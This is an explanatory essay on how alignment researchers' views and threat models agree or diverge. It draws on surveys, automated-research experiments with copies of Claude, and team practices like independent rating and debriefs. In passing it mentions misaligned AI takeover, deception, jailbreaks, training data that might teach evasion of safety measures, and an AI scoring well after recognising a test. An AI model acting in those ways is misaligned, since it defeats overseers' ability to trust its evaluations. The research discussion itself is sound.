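*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from 2022, gives the most detailed account of views within one team. Eight team members rated over 40 arguments for why AGI would lead to disaster, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. The write-up highlights 29 of the arguments.

| Result | Arguments | Examples |
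|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | A misaligned superintelligence could easily take over; some problems appear only in dangerous situations |
| Most disagreement | 4 | Survival requires a drastic act by a small group; researchers must be able to think of all the arguments themselves |
| Most controversial | 16 | The world cannot cooperate to avoid AGI; narrow AI systems are not enough; AI systems will think in alien concepts |

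The team largely agreed on several reasons why powerful AI could be dangerous, but was divided on many questions about what could be done. For example, members disagreed about whether limited AI systems could help people cooperate, and whether systems would become useful for alignment research before becoming good at deception. Such differences could lead two people with the same threat model to choose different projects.

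The team pointed out a weakness in its ratings, which is that members often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk. For example, one argument was that discovering that an AI system is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system that isn't planning to. Four members commented that they mostly agreed, but all four then defended the value of interpretability. The team regretted not asking for separate scores for each claim and its implications. Also, some members rated the original arguments, while others rated short summaries.

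The published tables sort the answers to each argument from agreement to disagreement, so they can't show whether the team had factions. Suppose four people rate two arguments, and each argument has two people who agree with it. The same two people may agree with both arguments, which would suggest two camps, or each argument may have a different pair of supporters. The sorted table would look the same either way.

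These ratings are now four years old. The organizer later wrote that the overall pattern probably still held, or might have moved somewhat towards disagreement. But the organizer had not repeated the survey and did not really know. By then the team was working on basically all the research directions it had drawn from the exercise, despite its disagreements.

Shah said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that he still found catastrophic misalignment plausible but knew of no compelling argument that it would happen by default. He was speaking for himself, not for DeepMind.

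He also described how quickly researchers can change their minds. Two or three years earlier, they had favored training AI systems on more alignment research so that the systems could help with it. Now they would rather filter that research out of the training data, because it might teach a system to act like a malicious AI or to evade safety measures. An old survey can therefore be out of date even on questions where most researchers agreed at the time.

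### Fifty-nine leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were due to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly were leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, but not all were alignment researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

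| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |

Some of the spread in the risk estimates comes from the wording of the question. One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Others seem to have used the term more broadly. The question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not just AI.

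People who accept the same threat model can still reach very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument, for example, has six steps, and the final risk is the product of their probabilities. If one person gave each step a 90% chance and another gave each step 60%, their final estimates would be 53% and about 5%. The first estimate is more than ten times the second, even though both people think every step is more likely than not.

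The respondents agreed more about preventing people from using AI to seize power: 43 of the 59 wanted the community to direct more or much more effort towards it. On misaligned AI, the average answer was −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less effort) to 2 (much more). People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

The question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more effort on one problem means less on another. A vote for less effort therefore doesn't show that someone considers misalignment unimportant.

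### Does the guest list explain the agreement?

One critic objected that the summit had selected for agreement. According to the critic, the organizers invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, and gave them memos in which prominent members of that cluster argued for more work on human takeover. The organizers then polled the guests and presented the results as the views of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that the guests represented only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

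The organizers accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic claimed. They had highlighted some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and the memos on risks from aligned AI were popular. Many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. The organizers also said their main impression from the survey was that views varied widely.

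Surveying like-minded people should make the field's opinions look more alike than they are. The objection therefore weakens the finding that most respondents wanted more work on human takeover, but not the finding that they disagreed about risk. If like-minded people give risk estimates from 5% to 95%, the whole field is unlikely to agree more closely.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) has nearly the opposite bias, because it deliberately sought a diversity of opinion. It draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree that a misaligned AI system might take over, and two explicitly rejected this idea. The other eight did not necessarily reject it, since not every topic came up in every interview.

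McLean concluded that the field was more split than outsiders might think. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, by a group at DeepMind, had concluded that researchers might agree more than their disputes suggested. Both conclusions can be right, because the DeepMind group compared explanations of the risk, while McLean also asked about strategy and past mistakes.

Eight of the 17 interviewees thought the AI safety community was too insular, and four thought its members did not think independently enough. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer to others without realizing it. The interviews recorded opinions about the community and did not measure how people form their views. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and several interviewees criticized, was available for an interview.

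### When an average hides the disagreement

An earlier survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked about threat models more directly. The researchers approached 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% of the probability among five scenarios and "other".

On average, researchers rated the scenarios about equally likely, but individual researchers favoured some scenarios over others. If five people each give 80% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other four, every scenario averages 20%, even though the five people hold strong and conflicting views. The real answers were less extreme, since most researchers also expressed high uncertainty.

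Researchers can also agree about the field's shortcomings. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Another write-up of the results, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that these researchers generally thought the field was not on track to solve alignment and that its agendas did not cover the plausible approaches well.

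More discussion may not settle disagreements about misalignment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Its 272 experts disagreed more about risks that have no historical record to calibrate estimates against, such as misalignment and the concentration of power. The study suggests that people who disagree should design research together to test their positions.

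### Safety researchers and everyone else

Alignment researchers can look united compared with other AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that humans can control, while those in the other saw it as an agent that humans might not be able to control. The table gives average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

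| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers clearly agreed about turning systems off. But all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave ratings. Seven people can average 1.29 only if at least five of them chose the lowest rating. An average of 3.57 is much less informative, because it could come from people who nearly agree or from people who are far apart.

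Most of these safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. The results may therefore reflect how one programme chooses and teaches its fellows more than what safety researchers believe in general.

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed who works with whom across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics researchers tend to study present harms such as bias, while safety researchers more often study failures of control and future catastrophes. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of these camps. About half of collaborations would have done so if people had chosen partners at random from two camps of these sizes.

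The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the authors in this network as mixed because their papers used terms from both fields. Yet the 83.1% can be derived from the published figures for safety and ethics researchers alone. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own camp. For every collaboration between the camps, this implies about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 collaborations, or 83.1%, were within a camp. The calculation therefore seems to have either left out the mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the camps, or assigned each of them to one side.

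The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work, and its safety category includes topics other than alignment, such as robustness. Like the studies of repeated collaboration, it recorded who worked together but did not measure how similarly they thought. Still, if few people work across the divide, alignment researchers may rarely have to defend their assumptions to colleagues who don't share them.

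### Agreement within a team and across the field

A survey of a whole field cannot show where the disagreement is. In this invented example, nine researchers in three teams estimate the risk of catastrophe.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 10%, 10%, 10% | 30%, 30%, 30% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Field B | 10%, 30%, 80% | 10%, 30%, 80% | 10%, 30%, 80% |

A survey would produce the same nine answers in both fields. In Field A, members of each team agree with each other but the teams differ, so the field would be better placed to have each team pursue its own approach. In Field B, every team contains the full range of views, so the field would be better placed to have members challenge each other before a decision.

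The published surveys do not sort their answers by team, so they can't show which of these fields alignment research resembles more. The DeepMind ratings show that one team disagreed about a lot in the same year some of its members agreed on a threat model. The organizer of the ratings hoped other groups would rate the same arguments, which would have allowed a comparison between teams, but apparently none did.

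## When AI agents do part of the alignment research

Even an alignment team whose members disagree can lose variety of ideas if it hands the work to copies of one AI model. The copies all come from the same training, so they tend to start from nearly the same assumptions, whereas people on a team have different educations and careers. Alignment teams now use such copies as agents that propose ideas, write code and run experiments with little help. Experiments with these agents involve actual alignment research, unlike most of the evidence so far, but applying their results to people is still an inference.

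### Nine copies on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model looked for ways to train a strong AI model with only a weaker one to supervise it. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The strong model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using labels from the weak model, which often gets this wrong. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

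gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model scores when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Each agent had its own workspace, but all nine posted findings to a common forum and could use each other's code. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools to examine the inside of the model or giving some training examples more weight. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

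That comparison between AI agents and people is weak because the two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked more than twice as many hours as two people could in seven days, even without sleep.

The agents' best method also worked well on mathematics problems (0.94) but less well on code (0.47). When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the method they tried as the agents' most effective. The full account identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested on Claude Sonnet 4.

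### Different starting points

A second team of nine agents worked on the same problem without assigned starting points. They soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers, or a little below 0.69.

To measure variety, the researchers had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment:

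variety = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of agents working on a given family. If all nine agents work on the same family, the variety is 0 bits. If each works on a different one, it is 3.17 bits. If seven work on self-training and the other two each try something else, it is about 1 bit. Variety held up in the team with assigned starting points and collapsed in the other.

This fits the worry about narrowing, but it compares only two teams. Agents on a team build on each other's findings, so one lucky discovery can improve the results of all nine. The measure also counts methods rather than assumptions, and two agents could use different methods because of the same mistaken view of the problem.

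More detailed guidance hurt the agents' performance. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to planning, coding and testing it. Without the sequence, they ran small experiments first and committed to a full test only if those worked. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance. Most of the list covered only a few approaches, and many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice. These lessons come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

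### A larger test finds no benefit

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a follow-up in which teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The teams succeeded with all ten, but usually settled on one type of method for each. For example, 98% of the proposals for stopping a model from telling users what they want to hear were to train it on better answers that it had written itself.

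The researchers also tested whether different starting points help, this time with 21 teams. The task was to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into helping with something harmful. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea for all five agents, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent.

Teams with five ideas began with more variety than those with one (1.9 bits versus 1.5), but the difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is equivalent to 92% of recent proposals coming from one family and 8% from another. The five ideas did not lead to better results either. Teams without human ideas finished highest on average, though the difference was within the margin of error.

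The August comparison is stronger evidence than the April one because it has seven teams of each kind, although it covers only one behaviour in one small model. Both results could still be right, because the April starting points were vague, while the August agents had to carry out a specific idea before moving on. The August agents also saw every method ranked by score, which may have drawn them towards the top-scoring one.

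Across the ten behaviours, teams that explored more widely did not score higher. Teams made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, when they tended to explore more, but that may be because the easiest gains come first in almost any search. When Chen and colleagues forced the agents to be original by rejecting unsurprising proposals, the winning method did much better in a separate test for power-seeking but worse in one for telling users what they want to hear.

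Removing the shared forum seemed to hurt performance, since a team without it achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement and a team with it achieved 23.3%, though each setup was run only once. This is consistent with Zollman's model, in which sharing less helps mainly when evidence is scarce. These agents could get evidence quickly, because testing a method took only about half an hour of training.

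### More copies, few new ideas

How agents talk to each other also affects how varied their ideas are. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups began with more varied ideas when each agent wrote alone before the discussion. Splitting the agents into subgroups kept them criticizing each other's ideas for longer.

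Assigning roles to agents was a poor substitute for real differences. Groups whose agents played experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, with an effective number of 4.7, compared with 8.1 for groups playing junior researchers. But an AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality (8.5 versus 7.9 out of 10).

Starting a project again may not bring new ideas either. In 2026, an alignment group reran two automated research projects from scratch, and both times the new agents arrived at much the same strategies and the same failures as the first ones. One rerun used a different Claude model, yet its agents chose the same obscure statistic as their main evidence without any suggestion from the researchers. Two projects are too few to show how common this is, but if reruns usually converge, their agreement is weak evidence that a result is correct.

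### When agreement is weak evidence

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that people could add up such agents' findings as if the findings were independent. The overall judgement that a system is safe could then be far too confident, even though each finding might be reasonable on its own.

Suppose five reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a safety test. If they make mistakes independently, all five miss it only 0.24% of the time. Now suppose they are copies of one AI model, and 20% of flaws are of a kind that every copy misses. Each copy misses 12.5% of the other flaws, so its overall rate is still 30%. But all five now miss a flaw 20% of the time, and adding more copies would not help.

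Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such common blind spots but do not measure them. Some evidence goes against this expectation. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole task 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. They found that OpenAI's Codex used methods as varied as those of the human teams, and that Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex.

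The number of analyses can overstate variety, since 20 attempts can each include many analyses and still resemble each other. For instance, Codex used the same standard type of regression in 95% of its attempts. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of attempts that endorsed it rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. Similarly, ten agents may all judge an AI system to be safe because of one sentence in their instructions.

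### What people and agents understand in common

When agents join a team, people also need to know what the agents are working towards. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied two research teams at work and their own use of agents. They found that giving everyone access to the same files was not enough.

In one team of scientists, an agent asked structured questions before it wrote any code, and the members worked out the answers together. Three people each gave a different answer to one question, which revealed a disagreement they could then settle. However, much of the discussion that settled such questions never reached the agent's files, so the agent might have the decision but not the reasons for it.

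The other team, which did machine-learning research, relied on regular meetings. Between meetings, members could believe they had the same goal while interpreting it differently. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person understood. These accounts come from a few people, and Lindley and colleagues have not tested the framework they based on them.

AI tools may also change how people depend on each other. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) find that scientists now work more independently within teams and divide the work more sharply. The change is concentrated in new teams and is much weaker in teams whose members had all worked together before. If a researcher asks an AI model something she would once have asked a colleague, she and the colleague lose a chance to notice that they disagree.

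An AI model might help by spotting such differences. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) used one to search the conversations of 20 pairs of people playing a video game. One player had written descriptions of the targets, and the other had better binoculars. The model looked for false beliefs, unsupported beliefs, contradictions between the players, and omissions, where one player didn't know something the other did. It found 1,447 mismatches, mostly omissions.

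The average number of mismatches in a pair's first three rounds correlated at 0.56 with the number in the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that this may only mean that some pairs always have more mismatches than others. They also compared mismatches with success in the game for only two pairs. An omission is not always a problem, since a team that divides its knowledge well will have many.

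An alignment team could check its meeting notes for statements that contradict each other. The team often doesn't know the truth, so it can't always tell which beliefs are false, but it can still notice when two statements conflict.

### Do the same tools make researchers think alike?

Some alignment researchers worry that people who consult the same few AI models will drift towards the kinds of work those models do well and the assumptions in their answers. If a popular model slightly favours one theory of how neural networks represent concepts, it could push thousands of people towards that theory at once.

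The evidence from science as a whole is mixed. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41 million natural science papers and found that those using AI methods covered 4.63% less topical ground than the rest. But most of the data predates chatbots, and the likely cause is that AI methods attract scientists to topics with plenty of data, which is different from scientists picking up a chatbot's opinions.

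Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 for changes after chatbots arrived. The range of topics stayed about the same in physics and mathematics. It shrank in computer science, but that decline began well before 2022. An apparent drop in the biomedical fields came largely from standard text, such as licensing statements, which made papers look more alike.

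Papers may be growing more similar in ways that comparing their topics would miss. *More of the same?* (2026) reports that a growing share of papers contain passages close in meaning to recent work, including passages that express the same idea, but it does not establish why. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that the code in data-science contest entries has become more alike in wording, but found no evidence that the entries' approaches have become more alike. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) even finds that scientists whose writing looks more AI-assisted work across a wider range of fields, though they may already have been more inclined to explore.

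There is little sign yet that AI tools have made scientists think alike, but none of these studies measured mental models or focused on alignment researchers. Scientists can study as many topics as before and still approach them with a narrower range of assumptions. A direct test would randomly assign researchers to interpret the same ambiguous result alone, with the same AI model, or with different models. If AI tools do make researchers think alike, those who used the same model should give the most similar interpretations.

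## What an alignment team should share and where it should differ

An alignment team can agree on some parts of its work and disagree on others, so the table splits the members' mental models into five layers. It lists what supporters of each view would advise. This advice is inferred, and nobody has tested it in alignment teams.

| Layer | Those who value similar models | Those who worry about narrowing | Those who value divided knowledge |
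|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Share it | Share it, so that colleagues understand unusual ideas | Share it, so that specialists can combine what they know |
| Roles and who knows what | Share | Share, but keep asking people instead of guessing their answers | Share |
| Standards of evidence | Share | Share, but interpret results separately first | Share, so that specialists can convince each other |
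| Current priorities | Share | Share for one project at a time | Share the goal and split the tasks |
| Threat models | Share | Differ | Give each one an owner |

The views conflict little over vocabulary and roles, because even someone who wants varied ideas needs colleagues to understand those ideas and needs to know who can test them. They conflict mainly over threat models, where a team is also least likely to find out whether it is right.

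### Words and roles

The support for sharing a vocabulary comes mostly from theory and a few case studies, but agreeing on terms takes little effort. Among the Mars rover scientists, disagreements tended to follow comparisons with Mars itself, perhaps because everyone assumed they understood Mars in the same way. An alignment team could look for such hidden differences by having each member judge some borderline cases. Suppose an AI system gives false answers because people rated such answers highly in training. Is that deception, or does deception require a plan? If members answer differently, they can use separate terms for false answers given with and without a plan.

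A definition can also settle a dispute without anyone noticing. A team that defines deception as requiring a plan may stop looking for systems that mislead people without a plan.

The case for sharing is strongest for knowledge of who does what and who knows what. This knowledge is part of both shared mental models and transactive memory, and both are associated with better team performance. A team can also check whether its members have this knowledge by asking them a few real questions.

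The drawback of dividing up knowledge is that people stop learning what a colleague already knows. Suppose five topics have one owner each, and each owner has a 20% chance of leaving within a year. The chance that at least one topic loses its owner is 67%. If two people know each topic and nobody covers more than one, the chance that any topic loses both is 18%, but this takes ten people, who could have covered ten topics.

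### What would change the team's mind

Shared standards of evidence should help a member who is right convince the others, as shared rules of proof do when a problem has a provable answer. Alignment questions rarely have provable answers, so this is an argument by analogy. Members can still agree before a test on what result would change their decision. They can also agree on how to argue, preferably before the team recruits people with very different views.

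A bad standard of evidence can damage every project at once. If the team accepts only experimental results, it may ignore dangers that existing systems are too weak to show. If it accepts any plausible story, it may never drop a threat model. The team could set different standards for different decisions, so that a weak hint is enough to justify a week's experiment but not to call a system safe.

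### Priorities and threat models

Members need to agree on what the team will do next, because one person's experiment often depends on another's code or data. The evidence for this is moderate. Similar task models were associated with better performance in infantry sections and many other teams, but those models covered much more than what to do next.

Members don't need to have the same reasons for supporting a priority. One may support a project on detecting lies because she fears that AI systems will plot against people, and another because he wants more reliable test results. The main risk is that the team keeps a priority after the reasons for it no longer apply, so it could give each project an end date, after which someone has to make the case for it again.

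The case for sharing a threat model is the weakest. Sharing one would let members rank projects on the same scale and plan with less discussion. But the evidence that similar mental models help comes mostly from teams whose work was scored or graded, and an alignment team may hold a wrong threat model for years without getting such feedback.

A single threat model may also lead a team to develop safeguards that fail together, just as copies of one AI model can all miss the same flaw. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) assesses seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail.

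Three of the techniques are relatively easy to add to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI system's ratings, and training a strong system with a weaker one's labels. Dung and Mai think the same five conditions might make all three fail. For example, the techniques might fail if systems become deceptive early in training, or if judging a system's work is not much easier than doing it. A team whose members worried about only one of these conditions would have little reason to notice the other four.

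Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers adjust a system's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Both techniques clearly fail under only one of the seven conditions, when the system generalizes from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai stress that these assessments are exploratory judgements. Some of them also conflict. In their summary table, they mark one technique, iterated amplification, as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in the text they call it potentially prone to both. The general point about shared weaknesses does not depend on these details.

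A reasonable compromise is for members to understand each other's threat models without having to believe them. Each person could try to describe a colleague's threat model until the colleague agrees that the description is accurate. This would give the team enough common ground to argue, although people who keep explaining a view may gradually adopt it.

### Six projects and two assumptions

How widely a team should spread its work across rival assumptions depends partly on how it divides the work. In this invented example, six researchers each run one project that relies on one of two assumptions. Exactly one of the assumptions is true, and the first has a 60% chance of being true. A project has a 30% chance of success if its assumption is true and no chance otherwise.

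If all six projects rely on the first assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁶), or 53%. If three projects rely on each assumption, three are sure to rely on the true one, so the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

| Projects on the first assumption | Projects on the second assumption | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 62% |
| 4 | 2 | 66% |
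| 3 | 3 | 66% |

Moving just one project to the less likely assumption brings most of the gain. Keeping all six on the first assumption would be better only if the team were more than about 86% sure of it.

The benefit also depends on how likely the second assumption is. If it had only a 20% chance of being true, with another 20% chance that both were false, an even split would give 53%, no better than putting all six projects on the first.

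Now suppose the researchers achieve much more together. A joint project with all six succeeds 80% of the time if its assumption is true, while a three-person project still succeeds only 30% of the time if its assumption is true. The joint project should rely on the first assumption, which gives it a 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% chance of success. Two three-person projects, one on each assumption, have only a 30% chance between them, because one of the two is certain to fail. The joint project is better unless a team of three with a true assumption could succeed at least 48% of the time.

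Searching for an explanation of a strange result may be more like the six separate projects, while building a large testing system may be more like the joint one. A team could therefore spread its early, small experiments over several threat models, then have everyone work on the threat model that gives the best results.

Team members can agree and still spread their work. Six people who all give the first assumption a 60% chance can choose an even split. But if they were all overconfident and gave it 95%, they would base every project on it and expect an 84% chance of success. If the right figure were 60%, their actual chance would be 53%. A colleague who doubts the assumption protects them from this, but so would a shared habit of admitting uncertainty.

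### Checking a system before release

A team with a week to decide whether an AI system is safe to release depends on close coordination. Before the week begins, members should agree on what their terms mean, what each person's role is, who can delay the release, and what result would justify a delay. They still benefit from having different threat models, because people with different models will test for different dangers.

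That benefit depends on a rule for combining their judgements. Suppose three testers each independently have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous flaw and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm.

| Rule for a second look | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one tester can require it | 94% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 65% | 3% |

If the testers think so alike that they always catch and miss the same flaws, they catch 60% under either rule. Majority voting therefore wastes most of the benefit of their differences. Letting any tester demand a second look uses more of that benefit, but only if the second look takes little enough effort that the team can tolerate frequent false alarms.

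In open-ended research, a wrong guess usually wastes a few weeks of work and the team can reverse it, so members can leave more questions unsettled while they run separate experiments, including which explanation of a result is right. Agreeing too early does them more harm than taking another week to agree.

### Rating alone before talking

Differences in a team help little if the first person to speak sets everyone's view. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* reports experiments in which pairs of people who discussed a question without first making their own estimates were much less accurate, because they considered a narrower range of answers. When people made independent estimates first, discussion did at least as well as averaging those estimates. It did better when the possible answers covered a wide range, because it helped people avoid very large errors.

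By analogy, discussing estimates of the risk of catastrophe might do no better than averaging them, because a probability can only lie between 0% and 100%. Discussion might help more with estimates of how many months a project will take.

Revealing the private ratings too soon can lead to worse decisions. In the first three of four hidden-profile experiments in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010), some participants received made-up information about what the other group members preferred. They were less likely to find the best option than people who knew nothing about the others' preferences, because they paid less attention to the facts that followed. This happened even when one of the others supposedly favoured the right option.

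In the last experiment, which used real discussions, 60 groups of three students chose among three job candidates (Jarrett, 2010, *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*). Groups that began by exchanging preferences were again much less successful. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start that way.

An alignment team could avoid this by having members rate a question alone, discuss the facts, and rate it again alone. They would reveal both sets of ratings only after the second round, which would also show how much the facts had changed members' minds.

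The procedure can easily break down. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has shared a spreadsheet for running surveys like the one her team took. It has a column for each person, which is convenient, but anyone who fills in a shared copy late can see what earlier colleagues wrote. Giving each member a separate copy would solve this. Members may also defend a rating just because they wrote it down, and a junior researcher may guess what the team leader thinks and write that.

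### Debriefs

After an event such as a failed experiment or a release decision, a team can hold a debrief to work out what happened and what to change. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues tested a structured version with US Navy command teams in *Guided team self-correction* (2008). They organized the discussion around an expert model of good teamwork, instead of chronologically as the teams usually did, and had members take a more active part.

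In the first study, with 25 teams, those that used the new method developed more accurate models of teamwork. In the second, with 13 teams, those that used it worked together better and had better results. The new method differed from the usual one in both its expert model and its greater participation, so the comparison can't show which contributed more to the gains.

The effect was also suspiciously large. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* and flagged the Navy research, which Tannenbaum had worked on, as one of three outliers. The difference was 3.81 standard deviations, which would put the average team with the new debriefs ahead of more than 99.9% of the others.

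The average effect across all samples was 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without the outliers. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the 0.67 as a 25% improvement. That figure matches a rise in rank from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not a 25% increase in performance. Many of the studies did not randomly assign people to debriefs, and 40 of the 46 samples used simulated tasks.

Still, the average debrief took only about 18 minutes, and longer sessions did not have clearly larger effects. Debriefs with an impartial facilitator seemed to work better (an effect size of 0.75 versus 0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator.

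*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide from the US health agency AHRQ, has the team leader ask what went well and what the team could improve, without blaming anyone. In an alignment team, it might be better for someone from another team to ask these questions, because a leader who has already interpreted an ambiguous result can discourage other views.

Debriefs could also entrench a wrong threat model. The Navy had an expert model of good teamwork, and an alignment team could probably adapt one for handing over data or reporting problems. But the alignment team has no expert model for deciding which dangers matter most. If it organizes every debrief around its own threat model, members' views may become more alike and more confident without becoming more accurate.

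### Reflecting alone

Teams can also reflect on their strategy before they continue. Gurtner, Semmer and Nägele (2007), in *Getting groups to develop good strategies*, studied 49 teams in which a commander and two specialists monitored a simulated airspace and communicated by e-mail. The teams met twice, a week apart. At the start of the second meeting, members of some teams reflected individually, other teams reflected as a group, and the rest did not reflect.

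Reflection improved performance, but individual reflection unexpectedly worked better than group reflection. Group reflection seemed to make commanders less active and to produce strategies too general to be useful. A research team can also settle on a strategy that is too general, such as "communicate more". It would do better to have each member write down one specific change, such as naming who should check the data before the next run.

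Gurtner and colleagues found that reflection worked partly by making members' mental models more similar. That is useful for roles and procedures, but for threat models it could remove differences that the team wanted to keep. The result may also depend on the setting, since a research team usually has a weaker hierarchy than the teams studied and more ways to communicate than e-mail.

### Rating again after a surprise

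The evidence for re-rating threat models after a surprising result is indirect. It comes mainly from the experiments in which teams that revised their mental models, or drew them as concept maps, coped better with a changed task.

Members can make a revision easier by writing down, before an experiment, how likely each result would be under each threat model. In the example with two rival assumptions, suppose the result is three times as likely under the second as under the first. The odds of the first against the second then change from 60 to 40 to 60 to 120, which gives the second a 67% chance. The best split of the six projects changes from four on the first assumption and two on the second to two on the first and four on the second.

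Without predictions, people can explain almost any result afterwards in a way that fits what they already believed. A threat model may be too vague to yield predictions, but that is useful to discover. Ratings also fluctuate without good reason, so a team could collect them after an uneventful month as well, to learn how large a change has to be before it is meaningful.

The most dangerous results may not be surprising, such as a good score from an AI system that recognized it was being tested. The team should therefore also rate its threat models on fixed dates and ask what it would expect to see if they were wrong.

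### When the team grows

A team of five has 10 pairs of colleagues, and a team of fifteen has 105. Members of the larger team can't rely on conversation to learn what everyone knows, so they need a written list of who handles what, and they should update it whenever someone joins or leaves.

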